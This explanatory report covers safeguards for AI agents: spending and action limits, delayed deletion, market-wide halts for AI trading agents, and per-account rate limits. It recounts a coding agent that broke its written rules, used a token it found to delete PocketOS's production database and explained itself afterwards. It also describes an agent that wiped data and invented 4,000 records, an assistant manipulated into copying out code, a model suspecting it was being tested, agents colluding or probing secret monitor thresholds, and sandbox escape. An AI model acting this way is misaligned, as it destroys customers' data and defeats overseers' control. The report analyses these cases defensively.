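Unlike ordinary software, an AI model may behave better when it suspects a test, so it would fail less often in testing than in real use. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged that it still had a reasonably full picture of the model's behavior. A small release to real users partly avoids the problem because their requests are genuine.

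How well a staged rollout caps damage depends on how much harm each user can cause. A faulty update sent to 1,000 machines in the first stage can crash at most those 1,000. But a person who uses an AI model to break into a widely used operating system can damage millions of machines outside the first stage. Limiting the number of users makes such an incident less likely but doesn't limit its size.

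## Spending and action limits on AI agents

In a case published in September 2026, an AI accounting agent at a financial services company made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000. In April of that year, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Neither incident involved an attacker. A limit on the number of calls could have stopped the accounting agent within minutes, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took only one request. Companies can protect against that kind of damage by restricting which actions an agent can take, delaying deletions and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them.

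### The accounting agent's $50,000 hour

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. A company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value, the marker a database uses for missing data. Its record-formatting tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct the problem, making more paid calls to other software each time. The loop also disrupted live business transactions, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases.

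The bill averages about $3.33 a call, and the agent made at least 250 calls a minute. A limit of 500 calls would have stopped it after about two minutes, at a cost of about $1,700 if the early calls cost as much as the later ones. A dollar limit would cap the bill regardless of the cost of each call.

If the month-end reconciliation normally needs 2,000 calls, the company might have to set the ceiling at 4,000, and the same failure would then cost about $13,000. A rule against repetition, such as halting the agent after the same tool has failed five times on the same record, could stop the loop much sooner without affecting ordinary work. European trading rules already require a similar stop for repeated executions.

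A spending limit does not protect billing databases, because a harmful change to a record may cost almost nothing. Churchill suggests that an agent working on these databases only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

### Cloud bills that arrive a day late

Many companies rely on budget alerts from their cloud provider, but an alert can't arrive before the billing data does. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small rented servers. The agent chose five servers with 48 processors each, plus supporting services, then applied its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS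 charged $6,531.30 to a payment card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Counting the agent's calls would have helped little here, because a server started with one request costs money until someone turns it off. The bill averaged about $270 an hour over a full day and would have kept growing even if the agent had stopped.

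AWS's billing data can lag behind actual spending by up to 24 hours, and its budget tool works from that data. By the time a budget takes effect, the total is roughly

loss ≈ budget + spending per hour × delay in hours.

With a budget of $100 and a delay of 24 hours, the DN42 agent could still have spent about $6,600. At the accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour, an agent could spend $1.2 million in the same time.

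Customers can also be wrong about what a cap guarantees. Morales, of the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap received an $18,000 bill. An attacker had sent 60,000 requests using a key that the customer had left public.

AWS takes only minutes to record a request to start a server, long before the cost appears in its billing data, so an alert on such requests arrives much sooner than a budget alert. A rule that refuses the request acts even sooner, and Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types in any account an agent uses. The rule must also limit the number of servers, because 240 single-processor servers offer as much computing power as five with 48 processors each.

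### One request at PocketOS

The operator of the DN42 agent concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". But PocketOS was already using Claude Opus 4.6 when its production data was deleted. Jer Crane, the company's founder, called it Anthropic's flagship model in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published the day after the deletion.

On Friday, April 24, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and used it to send Railway a deletion request. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted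 it for deletions. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and by then the rental companies had lost a day to manual work.

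The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and may produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. However, Crane confirms that the rules were in place, and they did not prevent the deletion.

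A similar failure had occurred in July 2025 at Replit, whose AI agent builds software for users. According to Cohesity, a data security company, someone had explicitly told the agent to freeze all changes and leave the production system alone. The agent wiped the production database anyway and made up 4,000 user records to fill the gap. Replit responded with changes that do not rely on the model following instructions. WitnessAI, another security vendor, lists these changes as automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

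In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count such incidents for the security company Cyera. From 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026, they identified 188 cases in which an AI system damaged a company's production systems without an attacker. The text lists 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm, while the chart shows 69 and 10. Deletion is far more common in both. That may partly reflect what people choose to report, because a deleted database makes a better story than an unexpectedly large bill.

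The table below applies one limit at a time to the three best-documented incidents. All results except those in the first row are estimates.

| Limit | Accounting agent | DN42 scan | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $6,531 | Database deleted |
| 500 calls in total | About $1,700 | Little change | Database deleted |
| Budget alert with a 24-hour delay | $50,000 | About $6,500 | Database deleted |
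| Ban on large servers | $50,000 | Much smaller bill | Database deleted |
| 48-hour delay on deletions | $50,000 | $6,531 | Database recoverable for 48 hours |

### Narrow permissions

A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane writes that nobody could restrict a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered four levels of access and that PocketOS's token had the broadest, though he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

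Three of Railway's four token levels restrict where a token works, whether across an account, within a workspace, or within a single project. Only the fourth, designed for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, grants permission for each type of action separately. A token limited to the right project might therefore still have been able to delete the database, but it would not have had access to PocketOS's other projects.

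A permission can also be broader than it looks. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Mandiant security test in which testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized exercise. They gave it a token for their own account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code to that account because the company had approved GitHub as a destination and its rule did not check whose account received the data.

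Railway also offers a separate connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue", but that depends on the agent having no other way to reach Railway. At PocketOS, the agent found a token on a developer's machine and sent its request directly to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send it commands.

### Delayed deletion

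Railway already had a safeguard that would have limited the damage. When a customer deleted a volume through the website's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Knight Capital had a comparable gap in 2012, when its position limit was not connected to the router sending the orders.

Another customer had run into this with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and pointed to documentation saying that API deletions were permanent. Railway therefore had enough information to predict the PocketOS failure. On May 1, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that API deletions would also wait 48 hours.

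Abdelwahab had described how the delay works in an earlier technical post. A deletion request marks the volume and sets a time for its removal. A background process erases the volume only after that time, which gives the customer a chance to cancel.

The delay protects data only if someone notices the loss in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But a volume deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday is permanently deleted at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and a company may not notice by then that an archive it opens once a month is missing. Made-up records like those at Replit could hide a loss for even longer.

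An agent can also destroy data without deleting the volume. If it has access to the database, it can overwrite every customer's name with a blank, and a delay on volume deletion would not apply.

### Separate backups

Backups protect against overwriting as well as deletion, as long as the agent cannot destroy them too. Crane says Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's request had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since begun delaying the deletion of backups as well.

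The eventual recovery shows that the data had survived in some form. But during an outage, a backup is useful to a customer only if they can find it and restore it quickly. The backup's age also matters, because a company that copies its database every night can still lose most of a day's bookings in an incident at 5 p.m.

### Approval for irreversible actions

Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent get explicit approval before it deletes data, makes mass changes, transfers money or shuts down cloud resources. They found that in almost all the deletion cases, a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository with no confirmation step for destructive actions.

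The confirmation must be something the agent cannot supply itself. Many websites ask users to type the name of what they are about to delete. This slows down a person who has clicked the wrong button, but an agent can type the name as easily as it sends the request. Crane wants hosting companies to ask for confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message.

The person approving an agent's action also needs information from a source other than the agent. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane for permission to delete a staging volume, he might well have agreed, because the request would have repeated the agent's mistake. Railway could have shown him which service was using the volume and when it last saved data.

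If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, its user will probably stop reading the requests, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed a window full of warnings in 2022. Requiring approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo keeps the number of requests down. Delayed deletion reduces it further, because many deletions can then be undone and don't need approval.

### Ceilings that apply before the money is spent

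A spending ceiling given to the model only as a written instruction can fail as PocketOS's written rules did, so software outside the model must enforce it. Khan's budget tool does this for single calls by reserving the most a call could cost before allowing it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) covers whole jobs, in which an agent may retry a step several times and return to earlier ones.

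The system has three parts. A worker, usually an AI agent, attempts a task. A gate, a separate check that the worker cannot alter, tests the result. A budget, fixed before the job starts, sets the maximum number of attempts and other limits. The job ends when a result passes the gate or the budget runs out, and the worker's claim to have finished has no effect.

The system applies its spending ceiling during each attempt as well as between attempts. Suppose a job with a $100 ceiling has spent $90 when a new attempt begins and gets stuck in a loop. If the software checks the total only between attempts, the agent can spend thousands of dollars before the next check. The accounting agent could have avoided the spending check in this way if its software had treated the whole hour as one attempt to fix one record.

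A sudden stop can leave work half done, so the system also reserves part of the budget for a written handoff. With $5 of the $100 in reserve, the agent would have to stop work at $95 and spend the rest recording what it had finished and what was left. Whoever takes over can then continue without paying for the same work twice.

Returning to earlier steps makes the maximum harder to calculate. Suppose one step writes ledger entries and the next checks the totals. If the totals are wrong, the system sends the work back to the first step and restores the attempts that it had already used. With a separate repair allowance for each step, the two could send work back and forth forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use a single repair allowance for the whole job. If step *i* may make *m*ᵢ attempts and the job allows *R* repairs, then

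total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ).

A five-step job that allows four attempts per step can take at most 20 attempts without repairs, or 60 if it allows two repairs. If each attempt costs at most $10, the job can cost at most $600, a limit its owner can calculate before approving it.

The paper proves that such a job will stop and that it cannot count as complete until every step has passed its gate. The researchers tested the spending ceiling but did not prove that it holds.

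When an agent makes payments itself, the authorization to pay can include a spending limit. A payment mandate states what the agent may buy, from whom, by when and for how much, and the payment provider refuses any charge that does not meet those terms. An agent with a mandate for one train ticket up to $120 could not buy a $150 ticket. The mandate must also either allow only one purchase or cap total spending across purchases.

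Limiting where an agent can send money matters as much as limiting how much it can send. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user who asked an agent to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent's code moved about 1,446 USDT (a token whose value tracks the US dollar), nearly the whole balance, from one of the user's wallets to another. A mandate limited to the original trade would have blocked the transfer.

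The amount should also depend on supervision, with a lower limit for an agent that runs overnight than for one that a person is watching.

### Limits that nothing enforces

While checking their own work, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits that they had declared but not enforced. One of them was an assumption behind one of the paper's mathematical results. Anyone reading the settings would have believed that the limits were active. A developer can test for this error by setting a ceiling of $1 and running a task that costs $2. The task should stop partway, and if it finishes, the ceiling is not being enforced.

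They also looked for gates that wrongly approve work, and found 47 in their own catalogue of jobs, all in code that had passed review. These gates passed whenever the thing they were meant to check was missing. For example, an empty file satisfies a rule that no payment in the file may exceed $5,000. An agent could also pass by deleting the file, even though the safeguard is meant to prevent deletion.

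A later audit found three checks that relied on the thing they were checking for their answer. A budget that relied on the agent to report its own spending would have the same flaw, as would an approval step that showed a person only the agent's description of its next action.

After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates caught every one. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage without changing the gates, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the results. The first test had largely measured whether the gates could catch faults that the researchers had already used to improve them. A company that tests its limits only against past incidents may similarly overestimate how well they work.

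### What agent software provides

Developers often start from a ready-made harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and controls when it continues. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their system with two recent ones, using the developers' documentation. In August 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a harness that caps the number of rounds an agent may work. According to its documentation, limits on cost, text processed and elapsed time will come later. A cap of 20 rounds does not limit spending, since one round might cost ten cents and another $50.

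Microsoft's Agent Framework limits how many times an agent can call tools within one request. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no documented cap for the framework on elapsed time or text processed that would stop an agent before it exceeded the cap. The framework and DeepSeek's harness were both changing quickly. DeepSeek called its harness a developer preview, and Microsoft described its looping feature as experimental. The researchers were promoting their own alternative and did not run the three systems against each other.

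Evidence about what companies do with these tools is thinner. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that 88% of surveyed finance professionals had no working governance framework for AI agents. The respondents chose to answer a LinkedIn poll, so the figure may not represent the industry. In regulatory filings, which are firmer evidence, 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. A firm may still cap what its agents spend without having a policy, or have a policy with limits that its software does not enforce.

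## AI trading agents and the proposed market-wide halt

In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on June 30, Sarah Breeden asked whether financial markets need a new kind of halt that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, worried that AI agents at many firms could react to the same event in the same way. Each agent could stay within its own spending ceiling and order cap while together they caused an enormous loss. Breeden did not say how such a halt would work. Researchers at Google DeepMind have outlined one for economies in which AI agents trade with each other. Experiments so far give mixed evidence on how similarly AI agents behave.

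### What regulators have said

According to Breeden, trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly. Agents that respond alike could amplify price swings in a stressed market, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. Besides a halt, she suggested studying whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, and whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

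She also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human to check everything agents do. If 1,000 agents each made one decision a second and a reviewer needed 30 seconds per decision, keeping up would take 30,000 reviewers working at once.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has raised similar worries since May 2024. In a speech that year, reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning again about collusion and volatility,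 and also that AI agents could threaten liquidity provision, the standing offers to buy and sell that other traders depend on, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Those offers disappeared during the 2010 flash crash.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited, and that it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46%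 had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents handle.

US regulators are at an earlier stage. In September, the CFTC (2026), which oversees futures markets, announced a series of public roundtables. The first was on October 28, and one of its two sessions covered whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone. The agenda listed topics for discussion but no proposals, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He also asked who is accountable for software that trades on a user's behalf, using the example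 of a refrigerator that invests in cryptocurrency (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026).

Clear liability would give each owner a reason to set tighter limits. It would do less to prevent a crash that a thousand owners each contributed to a little, because no single owner could have stopped it.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, came closer to Breeden's concern in a speech on November 16, when he warned that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behavior and disrupt markets (Coglianese, 2026, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). In a Federal Reserve survey published three days earlier, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits at AI companies, so the survey is poor evidence of concern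 about trading agents.

### Why a cap on each agent does not cap the total

Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a loss limit of $1 million, enforced by software that works perfectly. Each agent fails on 1% of days and loses the full million when it does.

If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, causing about $10 million in losses. More than 20 agents fail on about 1 day in 670. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

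Now suppose all the agents run the same model and fail for the same reason. They still fail on 1% of days, so the average loss is still $10 million a day. But the loss is zero on 99 days out of 100 and $1 billion on the other.

Using several models helps, but less than one might expect. If ten models each run 100 of the agents and fail independently, at least one model fails on about 1 day in 10.

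| How the agents fail | Average loss per day | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | Over $20 million on 1 day in 670 |
| In ten groups of 100 | $10 million | $100 million or more on about 1 day in 10 |
| All together | $10 million | $1 billion on 1 day in 100 |

A firm that watches only its own agent cannot tell these three cases apart, because in each one it sees a loss of $1 million about once every 100 days.

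Real agents would probably fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. Let *N* be the number of agents, *c* the cap on each, *p* the chance that an agent fails on a given day, and *ρ* the correlation between the failures of any two agents. The standard deviation of the total daily loss, a measure of how far it usually strays from the average, is

*c* × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)).

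With no correlation, this comes to $3.1 million. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing two agents, but it raises the figure to $10.4 million because it applies to all 499,500 pairs. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about $32 million.

Lowering every agent's cap to $100,000 would limit total losses on the worst day to $100 million, but it would also restrict normal business every day to guard against a rare bad day. A shared ceiling of $100 million would leave the individual caps unchanged, but someone would have to count losses across all 1,000 agents as they happened, even though the agents may belong to hundreds of firms that use different brokers.

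The example also assumes that a failing agent causes the same loss whether or not others fail too, but in a market the loss can be far larger when they fail together. If 1,000 agents may each sell up to $1 million of a share, together they can sell $1 billion of it. For a share that normally trades $500 million a day, that is two days of trading, possibly within minutes. The price falls for everyone who owns the share, including people who have never used an AI agent, and their losses don't count toward any cap on the agents.

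Business Quarter reports that the Bank's committee expects such effects could arise even when each system does what its owner intended. For example, if each owner has told an agent to sell when a share drops 5%, the first sales lower the price and trigger more sales, as stop-loss orders did in 2010.

Bank withdrawals raise the same problem. Barr said agents could speed up a run on deposits, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If a bank has a million customers and lets each move $5,000 a day, $5 billion can leave in a day without anyone exceeding the limit. Customers have always been able to do this, but few check interest rates and news about their bank every minute, as an agent could.

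Firms can also share a weakness without making similar trades. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes European Central Bank research that found that institutions using the same technology face common risks even when they use it for different tasks. If a bank used a model to detect fraud and a fund manager used the same model to choose investments, a faulty update would affect both. An AI company can reduce the risk from faulty updates by releasing each new version to a few financial customers first.

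### Whether AI agents act alike

Hansen and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether AI models follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment with AI models in place of its 32 financial professionals. Each trader received a private clue about whether an asset's value was high or low and could see how others had traded.

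A sensible trader in this position may ignore a good clue. Suppose each person's clue is right 70% of the time, and the first two traders both sell. The third trader's clue points to buying, but the two earlier clues apparently point to selling, so selling is the better bet if the price hasn't moved. The fourth trader learns nothing from the third's sale and faces the same choice. From then on everyone sells, whatever their clues. The first two clues are both wrong 9% of the time, and in those cases every trader makes the same mistake. Economists call this an information cascade. In a real market the price falls after each sale, which makes buying more attractive and cascades less likely.

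The AI models fell into cascades less often than the professionals did, in 0% to 9% of decisions compared with about 20%. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When they ignored it, they usually traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee take these results as early signs that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles.

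The models had relied on their own clues even when the trading history was better evidence, so Hansen and Lee gave them extra guidance on making the most profitable choice. The models then ignored their clues more often when that was more profitable, though they remained reluctant to follow the crowd. This result is less reassuring because a trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance.

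In the other variation, Hansen and Lee changed the colors that stood for good and bad news. The models did well when green meant that the asset was probably valuable, but made very few rational choices when red did. People tend to associate red with losses, and the models had apparently picked up this association from human writing. A misleading label could therefore cause correlated failure by fooling every agent that shares the association at the same moment, without any of them copying another.

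The experiment mainly measured imitation, but agents can act alike without imitating each other. In the laboratory, each trader had its own clue. If 1,000 agents analyze the same central bank announcement with the same model, they have nearly the same clue, and those that trust their own analysis will trade alike. The independence that Hansen and Lee found would then offer no protection. They left the effects of many firms using similar models to later research.

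Some of the work Hansen and Lee cite suggests that AI models resemble each other more than people do. In one study of price expectations, AI models' answers varied less than those of human participants, and Hansen and Lee saw a similar pattern in their own results. Another study found that models prefer the shares of large companies. Agents with that preference would tend to own the same shares, so in a crisis they could all be selling the same ones. The four models in Hansen and Lee's experiment, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are much weaker than current models, which may behave differently.

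Some evidence also supports Hall's fear of collusion. Hansen and Lee cite simulations in which trading algorithms coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Those algorithms learned by trial and error in a simulated market, so they differ from agents built on language models.

Central banks have begun a test that is closer to a real market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulation run by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Some of the simulated portfolio managers follow fixed rules, and others are language models. The researchers are studying how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not reported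 results. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes an April letter in which Breeden cited work of this kind in rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

In a simulation, the researchers can change one thing at a time, which isn't possible in real markets. For example, they could run the same price shock once with all managers using one model and again with the managers spread over five. The results will still depend on how the designers set up the market and on whether firms instruct their own agents in a similar way.

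### Circuit breakers for economies of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe what a circuit breaker for AI agents might contain. They start from the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in a network of specialized agents that hire each other, rather than in a single model. They propose confining such a network to a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Everything that enters or leaves would pass through monitored gates.

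The circuit breaker is one of many safeguards inside the sandbox. It would work as follows:

1. Software monitors the network for signs of trouble. These include volatility, a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools.
2. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software can respond locally. It raises the cost of transactions or limits the request rate, either for unusually fast agents or for one part of the market.
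3. The strongest response is a pause on all non-essential agent activity in the whole system.
4. A halt automatically refers the problem for analysis. Full activity resumes after the analysis has classified the problem and, if necessary, someone has contained it.

Trading would restart only after a diagnosis, whereas on US stock exchanges trading in a paused share resumes after a set time, whether or not anyone knows what went wrong. Many exchange-traded funds halted repeatedly under that system in August 2015. Waiting for a diagnosis should prevent some repeat halts, but it means the halt has no maximum length. Knight Capital's staff failed to identify a fault in one company's router in 45 minutes. A failure in a network of agents from hundreds of owners could take days to understand.

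A local response can leave most of the market running. If one group of 50 agents suddenly makes 20 times its usual number of transactions, the software can slow only those 50. This approach is less useful when 1,000 agents each trade at twice their normal rate, since none of them stands out.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small tax on every interaction between agents, modeled on proposed taxes on financial transactions. At one cent per interaction, an agent with 100 interactions a day would pay $1 a day, and an agent with 600 a second would pay $21,600 an hour. The tax would slow an agent only if the agent or its owner reacted to the cost. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in an hour kept making calls even though they cost more than $3 each.

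Stopping an agent may not stop the agents it has delegated work to. If an agent delegates to five others and each of those delegates to five more, an overseer has 31 agents to stop. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to keep track of all delegated work, and they call for procedures to resume it safely if the interruption was a mistake. They accept that automated overseers may need the power to stop agents, because people would react too slowly.

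The details of the monitoring would be kept secret from the agents to prevent them from planning around it. Some European stock exchanges also keep their thresholds secret, which may weaken the magnet effect. But the secrecy may not last long, because agents can make thousands of small attempts and observe which ones trigger a response.

The outline contains no threshold values, and Tomašev and colleagues do not test the breaker. The breaker also depends heavily on the sandbox, because it can pause every agent only if every transaction passes through a system that the operator controls. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, since the agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, and every channel that lets them do so is a possible way out of the sandbox. Trading agents that already send orders to public exchanges are not in a sandbox.

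### Who could operate a halt, and what it would measure

A stock exchange is the most obvious operator for the halt, since every order for its market passes through it. But its existing halts respond to falling prices, so they act only after the damage has begun, and they stop trades by people as well as by AI agents.

To halt only the faulty AI models, the operator would have to know which orders came from them. Banks face a simpler version of this problem. According to Coglianese, Barr warned that a bank may be unable to confirm that an agent acting in a customer's account has the customer's permission. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable cryptographic identity and registering it in a central directory under its legal owner. For a halt aimed at one model, the directory would also have to record which model each agent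 runs, and firms would have to update the entry whenever they switched models.

With that information, an exchange could measure how one-sided a model's orders are. If 1,000 agents decide independently and are equally likely to buy or sell, the gap between buyers and sellers will usually be around 32 agents, or 3% of the total. If 900 sold and 100 bought, the gap would be 80%, far too large to occur by chance. The exchange could detect it within seconds, perhaps before prices had moved much.

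The proposed halt could not distinguish a mistaken sell-off by the 900 agents from a justified one. If a company has just admitted to faking its accounts, selling is the right response, and a halt would delay a justified fall in the price. If the agents have all misread the same headline, their orders look identical. Somebody has to read the headline to tell the difference, which takes minutes. Slowing one-sided orders instead of stopping them would be a reasonable compromise, because it gives people time to check the news without halting trading when the selling is justified.

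AI companies could also intervene. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic serves many financial firms at once and can withdraw a faulty version of its model from all of them. It would struggle to know when to do so, because it does not see the orders that reach the exchange. It also has no control over firms that run open-weight models on their own computers.

Switching off a model could make a crash worse. Some of its agents may be buying while others sell, so a halt could remove buyers from the market, as the automatic pauses at individual trading firms did in 2010. An agent may also be halfway through a transaction. If it has bought $50 million of shares and the model is switched off before it can sell futures to protect against a fall, the firm holds the shares without the protection. A safer halt would let agents complete trades that reduce their risk and block the rest, but the firm's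 software, or its broker's, would have to identify those trades.

Unlike exchanges and AI companies, central banks and regulators have authority over many firms and markets, but they would need data quickly enough to use that authority. Breeden suggested that they could use AI for monitoring, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer model that simulates how its participants interact. A regulator could use such a model to test in advance how often different thresholds would stop trading unnecessarily. During a crash, the regulator would still rely on exchanges and brokers to block orders, and an instruction passed on by people might arrive too late. Even the manual halts of futures trading in March 2020 took about a minute.

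## Per-account limits on AI models and users who spread across accounts

In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to copy the abilities of its Claude models through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). It said the operators used the accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, each a request and the model's reply, between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is an average of only about 26 exchanges per account per day.

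AI companies limit how much each account can use, but these limits do not cap what one user can do with thousands of accounts. The limits are also based on usage, which can be a poor guide to harm. For example, in a British government test reported on December 1, 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. No provider's limit applies to open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers.

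### What a rate limit counts

A provider's rate limit usually caps how many requests, tokens, or both an account can use per minute or per day. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. Requests are easy to count but vary widely in size. A hundred requests of 200 tokens each use 20,000 tokens, while a hundred of 100,000 tokens each use 10 million. A token limit therefore tracks the provider's computing costs more closely than a request limit does.

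These limits mainly divide computing capacity among customers and control costs. If a provider can process a million requests an hour and one customer's faulty program sends 900,000, the other customers must share the remaining 100,000. Consistent with this, Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. A limit can also protect customers from their own mistakes, as with the accounting agent that cost $50,000 in an hour.

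Who is behind an account matters only when the provider wants to limit what a single user can get from the model. It hardly matters for sharing capacity, because the load is the same whether 20,000 customers send 100 requests each or one customer sends all 2 million through 20,000 accounts.

### The price of another account

If each account may send *k* requests a day, a user with *A* accounts can send

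total per day = *k* × *A*.

If each account is limited to 100 requests a day, a user with 20,000 accounts can send 2 million requests a day. That number of accounts is realistic, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The real limit is therefore the cost of getting another account and keeping it. Suppose an account costs *x* dollars to set up and lasts *d* days before the provider bans it. Leaving aside the price of the requests themselves, someone with a budget of *B* dollars for accounts can send

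total requests = (*B* / *x*) × *k* × *d*.

If an account costs $10 and lasts ten days at 100 requests a day, it yields 1,000 requests. Sending 16 million requests would take 16,000 accounts and cost $160,000. If stricter identity checks raised the cost of an account to $100 and faster detection cut its life to one day, the same 16 million requests would take 160,000 accounts and cost $16 million. Lowering the limit to one request a day would also raise the cost a hundredfold, but it would make the service useless to genuine customers.

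### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. A developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions, or its step-by-step solutions to programming problems, and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones.

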